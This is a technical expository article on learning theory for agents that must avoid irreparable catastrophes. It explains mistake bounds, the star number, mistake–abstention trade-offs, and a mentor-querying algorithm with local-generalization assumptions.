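# Local generalization and smoothness assumptions behind finite catastrophe guarantees

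## What a finite catastrophe guarantee promises

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes what follows and adjusts to improve. Most of the mathematical theory of such agents assumes that they can make up for any error later, so they can try everything and keep what works. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. In this literature, a catastrophe is an error that nobody can repair or offset later. A finite catastrophe guarantee is a proof that the total number of catastrophes, or their total probability, stays bounded over the agent's whole run, so proving only that catastrophes become rarer is not enough.

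An agent that must avoid catastrophes cannot learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them. It has to infer the danger from other evidence, so every guarantee of this kind depends on an assumption about how knowledge of one situation carries over to another.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A single choice between two actions shows that some assumption is unavoidable. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described two possible worlds. In the first, action 0 leads to heaven, where the agent earns one unit of reward at every step, and action 1 leads to hell, where it earns nothing ever again. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent must choose at the first step, before it has seen any evidence of which world it is in. Whichever action it picks, it earns nothing in one of the two worlds, where an agent that knew the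 world would have earned T, the number of steps in the run (the horizon). If it tosses a fair coin, its expected loss is T/2 in both worlds. More computing power would not help, because the agent cannot compute which world it is in from what it has seen.

Hutter repeated the example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and concluded that no single agent can do well in both worlds. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give a harsher version in which one action has unboundedly good rewards and the other has unboundedly bad ones.

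Some definitions make the problem disappear. Hutter suggested counting the wrong first choice as one error instead of T lost units, reasoning that an agent deserves little blame for a choice it had no information to make. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that an agent stuck in an inescapable hell counts as optimal under their criterion, since no policy could do better from there. That may be a fair way to judge an agent's reasoning, but it is a poor measure of safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead compare the agent with a reference policy that starts in the same place and follows its own path. The agent's regret is the gap between the two performances, which is T − 1 if the reference policy reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell.

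In an older puzzle of nearly the same name, the wrong turn is just as bad, but the agent can find out which turn that is without taking it. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this puzzle as a test problem. Heaven and hell lie at the two ends of a fork, and a priest at the far end of the corridor knows which is which. The best agent first walks away from its goal to ask the priest, then turns back.

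### What happens at each step

The formal results are for online learning, where the agent's performance counts from the first step, not only after training. Each of the T steps goes as follows.

1. An input arrives: whatever the agent can observe of its current situation, such as a camera image or a patient's record. In worst-case analysis an imagined adversary picks the input and may take into account everything that has happened so far.
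2. The agent decides whether to act on its own or to hold back. Depending on the model, holding back means either a query to a mentor (a supervisor who shows the action they would take in this situation) or abstaining, which means declining to act at no risk.
3. The agent takes its own action, takes the mentor's action, or does nothing.
4. The agent receives whatever feedback the model allows, and the next step begins.

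The agent learns from asking for help but not from abstaining. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can query a mentor. The mentor answers before anything irreversible happens, so a query both protects the agent and teaches it. Queries are also the agent's only source of feedback. Liaw and Plaut's model has no mentor. Abstaining always earns zero and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. To learn anything, the agent has to commit to a policy it already has, and it then sees a noisy reward that is at most 1 and has no lower limit.

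A safety guarantee must also limit the number of queries or bound the reward that the agent gives up by abstaining. Otherwise, an agent could be as safe as its mentor by querying at every step, or perfectly safe by always abstaining, without being of much use. A limit on queries usually requires their number to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient over time.

The feedback in step 4 is limited. In the 2024 model, the payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs. As Plaut and colleagues argue, an agent in the real world can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. Suppose one action carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and another a 0.01% risk. Both almost always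 end well, so telling them apart by trial would take something like a hundred attempts, and a hundred attempts at the riskier action produce at least one catastrophe with probability 63%. Close calls may give some information about the risk, but hardly an exact probability. Liaw and Plaut's agent gets more useful feedback, since a mild loss can indicate worse ones nearby.

The agent cannot see the payoffs, so they cannot influence what it does. A single proof about its behavior therefore covers every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions.

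### Three senses of "finite"

Papers on safe learning make at least three different promises, and it is easy to read one as another.

One such guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no catastrophe happens at all, where δ is a small number fixed in advance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this form in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. A constrained MDP (Markov decision process) is a model in which actions move the agent between states, and a separate safety cost has to stay below a limit. If the agent starts with a policy that respects the limit with room to spare, it can learn while keeping every later policy within the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extend this to certain problems with too many states to list in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in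 Constrained MDPs*. "Zero violation" here means that the expected cost of an episode stays within the limit, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a bad episode by chance. The environment also resets between episodes, which a real catastrophe would prevent.

A guarantee can also bound the expected number of catastrophes, for example at ten, however long the agent runs. This makes sense for a large fleet of cheap drones but means little for a single agent whose first catastrophe ends the run. Liu and colleagues show that when the agent knows only that a safe policy exists, and not which one it is, the total violation stays bounded with high probability. But their total lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so one episode that exceeds the limit by 3 and three that each stay under it by 1 add up to zero. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) counts only the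 excesses, so the same four episodes add up to 3. Only this stricter sum seems appropriate for irreparable harm.

The last promise is that the agent's total probability of catastrophe in excess of the mentor's goes to zero as the horizon T grows. Plaut and colleagues adopted it in 2024 as subconstant regret, with the mentor as the reference policy. This is possible even though risk accumulates over a longer run, because the agent knows T in advance and adjusts its caution to it. An agent that expects a million steps treats more inputs as unfamiliar, from the first step on, than one that expects a thousand. If the mentor has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, the agent's chance approaches about 2%.

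None of these follows automatically from the others. An agent with δ = 0.01 may err at all 10,000 steps in 1% of runs, which gives an expected count of 100. An expected count of three allows a catastrophe in every run. The vanishing total is the strongest promise if the agent sums the risk over all steps and the mentor is perfectly safe, because an expected count that goes to zero is bounded, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the expected count.

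### Why sublinear regret is not enough

The standard goal in online learning is sublinear regret, which means that total regret may grow, but more slowly than T, so the average per step goes to zero. The table shows what this allows, assuming a mentor who never errs and an agent with the same independent risk at every step. That risk depends on the planned horizon.

| Risk per step | Expected catastrophes, T = 100 | Chance of none, T = 100 | Expected catastrophes, T = 10,000 | Chance of none, T = 10,000 |
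|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 10 | 0.003% | 100 | practically zero |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 1 | 37% |
| 1/(T√T) | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 | 99% |

All three agents have sublinear regret. As the horizon grows, the risk per step of the agent in the top row falls from 10% to 1%, so its average performance looks excellent. But its expected number of catastrophes rises tenfold and its chance of getting through the run falls to almost zero, so it keeps none of the three promises. The agent in the middle row keeps only the promise of a bounded count. Only the agent in the bottom row has subconstant regret, which means that its total regret shrinks as the horizon grows.

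Work on constrained MDPs has the same gap. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives an algorithm for which the fraction of clearly unsafe episodes goes to zero, and acknowledges that this does not make every episode safe. Liu and colleagues object that violations growing with the square root of the number of episodes may be unacceptable for autonomous vehicles or power systems. A better algorithm alone will not close the gap, because *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) proves that any algorithm with low enough regret on every problem must, on some problem, accumulate violations that grow at least as fast as the square root of the horizon. Avoiding that bound requires extra knowledge, such as a "do-nothing" policy that the agent can use until it has learned more.

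The table counts every catastrophe as one unit of regret, but an early catastrophe that removes all the agent's later reward, as hell does, adds close to T. A probability p of falling in then contributes about pT to the regret, which can stay sublinear only if p goes to zero as T grows. This is why Plaut and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, can aim for sublinear regret in reward and still rule out likely catastrophe. Whether a regret bound implies safety therefore depends on how much regret a catastrophe adds.

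### Terms used in the assumptions

Suppose an agent has to learn when to brake, and its only input is the distance to the obstacle ahead. A *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the learner assumes contains the right one. Here it could contain every rule of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c meters". When the rules choose actions, the class is usually called a policy class. The problem is *realizable* if the true rule is in the class. This holds if the true rule is to brake below 12 meters, but not if it also depends on whether the road is wet. When the agent learns from a mentor, realizability means only that the mentor's policy is in the class, not that the policy is correct.

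The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The braking thresholds have VC dimension 1 because any single distance can get either label, but no threshold brakes at 20 meters and not at 10. Intervals on a line ("act if the reading lies between a and b") have VC dimension 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains two outer points and leaves out one between them. The difference is large for an agent that must not err. If it has seen only points outside the interval, it can never be sure that the next one is also outside. Intervals therefore have an infinite star number, which is the largest number of points where some rule's label can be changed at any one point, with the others unchanged, without leaving the class.

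The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the true rule is in the class. With 1,024 possible thresholds it is 10, because the adversary can halve the remaining range ten times, each time asking about the middle and declaring the learner's answer wrong. With a continuum of thresholds the halving never ends, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, even though the VC dimension is still 1.

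That attack requires an adversary that can choose each input exactly. Inputs are *sigma-smooth* if the adversary picks only a distribution at each step, and no region gets more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform draw. With σ = 0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1, an interval of length 0.01 gets at most 10% of the probability, so the adversary cannot keep hitting the shrinking gap around the true threshold. A finite VC dimension d is then enough for learning. If the learner sees the right answer after every step, it makes at most on the order of d log T + 1/σ mistakes over T steps, according to a bound that Plaut and colleagues use in 2025. The bound grows very slowly with T but has no upper limit, so if every mistake were a catastrophe, it would not be finite in any of the three senses. Plaut and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that an agent with limited queries cannot avoid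 mistakes altogether, even under these conditions.

The guarantee therefore needs an assumption that limits the harm from the remaining mistakes. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If the risk of an action is 1% here and L is 0.02 per meter, the risk one meter away is at most 3%. Fifty meters away, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. Local generalization applies the same idea to advice. It assumes that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a nearby input.

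Proofs often combine several assumptions, but the table lists the main ones separately. The 2024 result of Plaut and colleagues requires a mentor, local generalization and a simple policy class. Liaw and Plaut assume Lipschitz rewards and a point where acting is known to be beneficial.

| Assumption | What it takes as given |
|---|---|
| Simple hypothesis class | The right rule belongs to a set that the learner knows, and that set is small by some measure such as the Littlestone dimension. |
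| Local generalization with a mentor | A supervisor answers when asked, their action stays almost as safe for nearby inputs, and the agent can tell how near an input is. |
| Known safe starting set | Before learning starts, the agent has some inputs, actions or a whole policy that are certainly safe, often with a margin. |
| Bounded function-space norm | The risk function is no more irregular than a stated limit, relative to a chosen measure of similarity between inputs. |
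| Prior that contains the truth | The agent's initial beliefs give the true environment (or a close approximation) some probability, and the agent can compute how evidence changes those beliefs. |

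## Limiting the complexity of the hypothesis class

The first assumption is that the right rule belongs to a known and simple set of rules, the hypothesis class. Each correct answer that the learner sees then eliminates some candidates. For example, if the candidates are braking thresholds and the learner knows that it should brake at 10 meters and not at 20, only the thresholds between the two remain. Learning theorists call the remaining candidates the version space. If the class is simple enough, these candidates soon agree on most inputs, including many that the learner has never seen, without any assumption about how the risk changes from one input to the next.

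### Bounds on the number of mistakes

If the learner sees the correct answer after every step and the true rule belongs to a hypothesis class with Littlestone dimension d, the learner can limit its total mistakes to at most d, no matter how many steps there are.

The standard optimal algorithm, from Nick Littlestone's work in the 1980s, achieves this. For each input, it splits the version space into the rules that answer 0 and the rules that answer 1, computes the Littlestone dimension of each part, and gives the answer of the part with the larger dimension. The two parts cannot both have dimension d, because the adversary could then force one mistake on this input and d more afterwards, which is above the class's limit of d. So each mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least one. After d mistakes the dimension is zero, and all the surviving rules agree on every input.

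This is already a finite catastrophe guarantee in the sense that it bounds the number of catastrophes. For the 1,024 thresholds in the previous section, the bound is ten. An operator who can afford to lose ten cheap drones, and who learns after each flight what the drone should have done, doesn't need a mentor, a safe starting point or a smoothness assumption.

A finite dimension does not help an agent that must avoid every mistake. The dimension limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not how much harm each one does. It is zero only if the class contains a single rule, so the adversary can force at least one mistake whenever the class contains more than one.

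Few classes have finite Littlestone dimension, and even a continuum of thresholds does not. Assuming σ-smooth inputs avoids this problem, but the bound of order d log T + 1/σ from the previous section grows without limit as T increases. The growth is slow, since the natural logarithm of T is about 14 for a million steps and about 28 for a trillion.

### One fatal interval

Plaut and colleagues (2024, Theorem E.3) show how badly an agent can fail, even with a simple hypothesis class, when nothing limits the harm of a mistake. Each input is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, not chosen by an adversary. The agent knows that the mentor takes action 1 inside some interval and action 0 outside it. The class of intervals has VC dimension 2. The agent may query the mentor, but the number of queries must grow more slowly than T. A step is perfectly safe if the agent's action matches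 the mentor's and certainly catastrophic otherwise.

Under these conditions, the worst-case probability of catastrophe goes to 1 as the horizon grows, even though the mentor never errs.

The proof is easy to follow with numbers. Take a million steps and 1,000 queries.

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into √(1,001 × 1,000,000) equal sections, which is about 31,600. Pick one at random and make it the mentor's interval.
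2. A query in any other section reveals only that this section is not the special one. A thousand queries can check at most 1,000 sections, so the chance that one of them hits the special section is about 3%.
3. About 32 of the million inputs land in the special section. The chance that none does is negligible.
4. If the agent has not found the special section, it has no reason to treat it differently from the other unchecked ones. If it takes action 0 in all of them, it fails on its first visit to the special section. If it ever takes action 1 in an unchecked section, it is right with a probability of about 1 in 30,600.

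The agent therefore causes a catastrophe with a probability of about 97%.

The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than the number of steps. With 2,000 sections, the agent would have an even chance of finding the special one, and with 100 million, probably no input would ever land in it. If the number of queries is sublinear, there is a gap between these two limits, and it widens as the horizon grows. If the agent makes √T queries, its chance of finding the special section falls from about 10% over ten thousand steps to 1% over a hundred million. Even with 100,000 queries in a million steps, the same construction still produces a catastrophe at least 64% of the time.

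The proof works even for a class that is, by the usual measure, about as easy to learn as possible. Intervals have infinite Littlestone dimension, but for a fixed horizon the proof uses only 31,600 rules, one for each section, and this smaller class has Littlestone dimension 1. A learner with full feedback could answer 0 until corrected, and the correction would reveal the special section, so it would make at most one mistake. In this setting, that one mistake is the catastrophe. The class does not have to change with the horizon either, because the same argument works for the rules that each single out one whole number, if the inputs come from the first 31,600 numbers.

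To survive problems like this one, an agent needs either a limit on the harm each mistake can do or a way to avoid mistakes entirely. Local generalization limits the harm, but smoothness without a simple hypothesis class fails too, as the next section explains. The agent can avoid mistakes entirely if it can hold back whenever it is unsure.

### Acting only where the surviving rules agree

Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed learners of this kind in 1988, which may decline to answer but must never answer wrongly. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied them in 2010 under the name perfect selective classification. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015), El-Yaniv and Wiener found that the best strategy is to predict only where all the surviving rules agree and to abstain everywhere else. The braking learner above would brake below 10 meters, drive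 on above 20, and abstain in between.

If the true rule is in the class, this learner is certain, not just highly likely, to make no errors on any sequence of inputs. No other error-free learner with the same information can abstain less, because wherever two surviving rules disagree, either answer would be wrong if the other rule were the true one.

The learner's certainty is justified only if the class contains the correct rule. Suppose the right braking distance is 12 meters on a dry road and 30 on a wet one, but the class contains only fixed distance thresholds. After a few dry weeks, every surviving threshold is close to 12 meters. On the first wet day, with an obstacle 20 meters ahead, none of these thresholds is large enough to trigger braking, so the learner is certain that it can drive on. It discovers that every remaining rule is wrong only after the car has crashed. Assigning probabilities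 to the rules instead of eliminating them does not solve the problem, because the prior also has to include the correct rule (a later section covers this).

Even with the right class, an adversary can force a learner to abstain many times before it can be certain. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) studies a setting in which an adversary picks every input and the learner has separate limits on mistakes and abstentions. With the 1,024 thresholds from the earlier example, a learner that must never err may have to abstain 1,023 times, because the adversary can always choose an input and an answer that eliminate only one threshold. If the learner may make one mistake, it needs only 43 abstentions. With two mistakes it needs 16, and with ten it needs none. A small allowance for error helps so much because the learner can guess whenever a wrong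 guess would leave only a few thresholds, and save its abstentions for inputs that divide the version space more evenly. An agent for which the first mistake is fatal has no such allowance, and with a continuum of thresholds the adversary can make it abstain forever.

### The star number

Avoiding errors is easier when the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. If the learner also sees the right answer even after abstaining, an error-free learner of thresholds abstains fewer than 30 times on average in a million steps, but one of intervals may have to abstain at practically every step. The VC dimensions of the two classes, 1 and 2, don't reflect this difference.

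*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduced the star number, a measure of a hypothesis class's complexity. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a central rule and, for each point, another rule that differs from the central one at that point but agrees with it at the others.

The star number of thresholds is 2. With one point on each side, the threshold can move past either point without changing the answer at the other. A third point would share a side with one of them, and moving the threshold past the farther of those two would also change the answer at the nearer.

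The star number of the class of intervals is infinite. However many points are chosen on the line, the class contains an interval that misses them all and, for each point, a tiny interval that covers only that one. The sections in Theorem E.3 form a star of this kind with more than 31,000 points.

A symmetry argument bounds the chance that the learner abstains. Suppose the learner has seen m random inputs and another arrives. All m + 1 inputs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have come last. The learner has to abstain on the last input only if some rule in the class agrees with the truth on the other m inputs and differs from it on the last. The inputs that would make the learner abstain if they came last form a star around the true rule, so there are at most s of them, where s is the star number. The chance of abstaining is therefore at most s/(m + 1).

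Over a million steps, these chances add up to at most about 14.4 times s, or about 29 for thresholds. Hanneke also proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inputs still in dispute after m answers have a total probability of at most (21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/m. For thresholds, with 10,000 answers and δ = 1%, this bound is about 1.3%.

If the star number is infinite, no such guarantee can hold for every distribution. Suppose the inputs are drawn at random from a star with far more points than there are steps, and the central rule is the true one. Nearly every input is new, and for each new input some rule differs from the true one only there, so an error-free learner has to abstain almost every time. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that an error-free learner can keep its abstentions sublinear if and only if the star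 number is finite.

Hanneke and Yang's main result for noiseless problems suggests that settling for a very low error rate instead of strict certainty would not help much. Their learner can look through an unlimited pool of inputs and choose which answers to ask for. To get its error rate below ε in the worst case, it still needs at least on the order of s or 1/ε answers, whichever is smaller. An agent needs an error rate well below 1/T to get through T steps. For intervals, that takes on the order of T answers, even though the learner chooses its questions. For thresholds, on the order of log T answers is enough.

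The same theory applies to an agent with a mentor, because the agent can ask the mentor wherever the error-free learner would abstain. The algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) requests an answer only when the rules consistent with the data so far, called the version space, disagree. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) proves that the number of requests is at least the size of the smallest subset of the data that gives the same version space. If an agent has seen only points outside the mentor's interval, dropping any one of them would let some tiny interval back into the version space, so the agent must have asked about every point.

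When the star number s is finite, the result is much better than Theorem E.3 might suggest. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the mentor's rule is in the class, the agent matches the mentor at every step, so its regret is zero. The expected number of queries grows only like s log T, and the result requires no smoothness assumption.

Unfortunately, finite star numbers are rare. Hanneke and Yang point out that the star number is infinite for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes and for linear separators in two or more dimensions, which divide the inputs with a straight line or a flat surface. These are among the simplest classes in practical use, so a class rich enough to describe the behavior of a capable agent is unlikely to have a finite star number.

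Restricting the shape of the rules can make the star number finite. For intervals between 0 and 1 that are at least w wide, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is between about 2/w and 2/w + 2. If every danger zone covers at least a tenth of the range, the star number is at most 22, and an error-free agent needs no more than about 317 queries on average in a million steps. If a danger zone can be as narrow as one of the 31,600 sections, the star number is about 63,000 and the bound rises to about 911,000 queries, or nearly one per step. Theorem E.3 therefore depends on allowing arbitrarily narrow danger zones. Requiring a minimum width rules them out, but that is an assumption about the geometry of the inputs, which the hypothesis class was supposed to make unnecessary.

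### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Researchers have recently studied how much a learner gains by accepting a few mistakes, mostly using a model proposed by Goel and colleagues. In this model, clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of inputs it chooses. The learner does not know which inputs are clean, but it sees the correct answer after every step. Mistakes count on all inputs, but abstentions count only on clean ones, because it is reasonable to abstain on an input the adversary planted. The paper's examples are a doctor faced with symptoms outside their expertise and a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in unfamiliar weather.

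A learner that knows the clean distribution can greatly reduce its abstentions on clean inputs by allowing a small increase in mistakes. Goel and colleagues gave a learner that makes on the order of d² log T mistakes, where d is the VC dimension. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve this to at most d log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes and an expected 2T/β clean abstentions, for any positive β the operator chooses.

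Their learner keeps a single score for the complexity of the version space. For each k from 0 to d, it takes the probability that the surviving rules can label k random clean inputs in every possible way, multiplies this by β to the power k, and adds up the results. When an input arrives, the learner computes what the score would be after each of the two possible answers. If both scores would stay above three quarters of the current score, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the higher score.

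A mistake therefore cuts the score by at least a quarter. The score starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, which gives the limit on mistakes in every run. For abstentions, both scores can stay high only if the new input greatly increases the number of ways the survivors can label random inputs. The proof shows that a clean input does this with probability at most 2/β.

For intervals (d = 2) and a million steps, the two bounds work out as follows.

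| β | Most mistakes possible | Bound on expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 16 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 7 | 1,000,000 (no restriction) |
| 0.15 | 0 | over 13 million (no restriction) |

If the operator can tolerate abstentions on a fixed share of steps, the learner's total number of mistakes is bounded. With β = 200, the learner abstains on at most 1% of steps in expectation and makes no more than 36 mistakes, however long it runs. This guarantee might satisfy the owner of a large fleet of cheap drones.

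It does not help an agent whose first mistake is fatal. The limit on mistakes falls below one only if (1 + β)^d is less than 4/3. Even for d = 1, this requires a β below 1/3, where the bound on abstentions exceeds six times the number of steps. At such settings, the learner also abstains whenever the surviving rules disagree, because any set of surviving rules has a score of at least 1, which is now more than three quarters of the current score. This makes it an error-free learner, whose abstentions again depend on the star number.

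Knowing the clean distribution is a strong assumption. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) notes that the original algorithm needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that estimating those answers in the straightforward way would take a number of samples that grows as a power of T, with an exponent that increases with d.

They also prove that a learner can do worse when it does not know the distribution. For some class of VC dimension 1, every such learner has a combined total of mistakes and clean abstentions at least on the order of √T. Their proof uses a tree in which every node has many branches, and each rule marks the nodes along one path from the root. With a million steps, the run consists of about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 steps. Each block shows the learner random children of one node on the hidden path, and only about one child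 in a thousand is on the path itself. A prediction about a child that has not appeared before is therefore wrong about once in a thousand times. Only one block is clean, and the learner cannot tell which, so an abstention also has about one chance in a thousand of counting against it. Whether the learner predicts or abstains, its expected total grows by roughly a thousandth per step, or on the order of 1,000 over the run.

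Learners that do not know the distribution can now reach this limit, at least against an adversary who fixes all the planted inputs in advance. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d, with on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) clean abstentions, up to logarithmic factors, for any α between 0 and 1/3. Blanchard and colleagues reduce these to T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, and prove that no learner can do better in general by more than a constant factor. For d = 1 and a million steps, balancing the two bounds used to give about 32,000 mistakes and as many clean abstentions, and now gives about 1,000 of each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

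These rates are easier to compare in terms of φ, the share of steps on which the operator accepts clean abstentions. A learner that knows the distribution can keep its mistakes to the order of d log(1/φ), while one that does not know it needs on the order of d/φ. Neither bound depends on the horizon if φ is fixed, but sublinear abstentions require φ to go to zero as the run gets longer, and both bounds then grow without limit. For at least one class of VC dimension 1, no learner that does not know the distribution can guarantee both bounded expected mistakes and sublinear clean abstentions. Yu and Blanchard prove that, for this class and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected clean abstentions.

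This dilemma does not arise for classes with a finite star number s. The error-free learner makes no mistakes on planted inputs either, and because it sees the correct answers to them, they can only shrink its version space. Its expected number of abstentions on clean inputs still grows no faster than s log T, and it does not need to know the distribution. For all other classes, an agent that must never err will, in the worst case, abstain on a fixed share of its steps, and possibly on nearly all of them.

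An error-free learner also has to see the right answer after it abstains. Otherwise it would see answers only for inputs whose answers it had already determined, so its version space would never shrink and it would keep abstaining on the same inputs. Blanchard and colleagues consider censored feedback as well, where the answer stays hidden after an abstention, and obtain nearly the same trade-off for planted inputs fixed in advance. Their learner can manage without those answers because it learns from its mistakes.

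## Asking a mentor and assuming local generalization

For most hypothesis classes, an agent that must never err may have to hold back on a large share of its steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (ICML, 2025), Plaut and colleagues let the agent make mistakes but limit the harm each one can do. Their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026), extends the result to agents that also pursue reward.

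Plaut and colleagues start from the premise that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations that were missing from its training in the lab, where every error is recoverable. In those situations, it should ask a person who is ready to take over, such as a backup driver or a supervising surgeon. Their result, as summarized on their conference slides, is that if an agent can learn a policy class when no error is catastrophic, it can also learn the class when some errors are, provided that it has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

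### What the inequality assumes

Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at a step if the agent takes action a on input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action on x. Local generalization assumes that some constant L satisfies the following inequality for every pair of inputs x and x′, at every step:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side compares two actions on the same input x, the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′. The right side is L times the straight-line distance between the inputs, each a list of n numbers. Suppose the mentor brakes for any obstacle closer than 12 meters, and L is 0.02 per meter. If the agent is 11 meters away and copies what the mentor did at 13 meters, it drives on. The inequality implies that driving on at 11 meters is at most 4 percentage points riskier than braking.

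This condition restricts the mentor as well as the environment. If the mentor takes the same action on both inputs, the left side is zero even if the risk jumps between them. The inequality matters only where the mentor's action changes, and there both actions must be almost equally safe. For example, driving on must be nearly as safe as braking just inside 12 meters. The construction in Theorem E.3 violates the condition because the wrong action is fatal right up to the edge of the special section.

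An erratic mentor also violates the assumption. Suppose action 0 is always safe and action 1 always carries a 10% risk. A mentor who takes action 1 on every input satisfies the inequality, but one who usually takes action 0 and mistakenly takes action 1 on scattered inputs violates it for any value of L, because the mistakes lie arbitrarily close to inputs where the mentor acts safely. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

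A more familiar assumption is that the payoff of each action is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. If the mentor is also optimal, meaning that no action is ever safer than theirs, local generalization follows with constant 2L. The proof has three steps, where D is the distance between x and x′.

1. Moving from x to x′ changes the payoff of any action by at most LD, so μ(x, m(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, m(x′)) − LD.
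2. The mentor is optimal at x′, so μ(x′, m(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, m(x)).
3. Moving back to x costs at most another LD, so μ(x′, m(x)) ≥ μ(x, m(x)) − LD.

Together these give μ(x, m(x′)) ≥ μ(x, m(x)) − 2LD. The mentor is also optimal at x, so the borrowed action m(x′) cannot be safer than m(x), and μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) lies between 0 and 2LD. Step 2 fails for a suboptimal mentor, so smooth risk alone does not rule out the careless mentor above.

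### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The agent uses a default learner, which can be any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well when errors are harmless. It also has an initially empty memory of inputs and the mentor's answers to them. In the 2026 version, each step goes as follows.

1. An input arrives, and the default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks in its memory for the nearest input on which the mentor took *that same action*.
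3. If this input lies within a distance ε, the agent treats the situation as familiar and follows the proposal.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the input and the answer to its memory.
5. Whether or not the input is familiar, the agent tosses a biased coin that tells it to query on about k of the T steps. The default learner trains on the answers to these random queries.

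Suppose ε is 1 meter, and the memory holds two answers from the mentor, who braked at 11.5 meters and drove on at 14. An obstacle now appears at 12.3 meters. If the default learner proposes braking, the agent brakes without asking, because the mentor braked at a distance only 0.8 meters away. If it proposes driving on, the agent asks, because the nearest example of driving on is 1.7 meters away and the closer example of braking is no evidence that driving on is safe.

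Starting with an empty memory also solves the Heaven or Hell problem. At the first step, the agent has no supporting example for any action, so it asks the mentor and goes where the mentor would go.

On a familiar input, the agent follows its own proposal even if a coin flip has just made it ask the mentor. This simplifies the proof, and the regret bound would still hold if the mentor's answer took precedence.

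The agent needs to know the policy class and the horizon T, and it needs a distance oracle that returns the distance to the nearest stored input with a given answer. It does not need to know L or how the inputs translate into numbers.

### Multiplying the number of mistakes by their cost

Plaut and colleagues bound the agent's total loss, compared with the mentor's, by checking what can happen at a single step.

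- If the default learner proposes the mentor's action, the agent takes that action whether or not it asks, so it loses nothing.
- If the proposal is wrong and the input is unfamiliar, the agent asks and takes the mentor's action, so again it loses nothing.
- If the proposal is wrong and the input is familiar, the memory contains an input x′ within ε on which the mentor took the proposed action. By local generalization, that action is at most Lε worse than the mentor's.

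Only wrong proposals can therefore cost anything, which gives the central bound:

total expected loss ≤ L × ε × (expected number of wrong proposals)

The complexity of the policy class limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization limits the harm from each one. The resulting regret bound also limits how much the agent's chance of a catastrophe during the run can exceed the mentor's on the same inputs. If regret is defined by the stricter measure, which compares the logarithms of their survival probabilities, the bound gains a factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest possible payoff.

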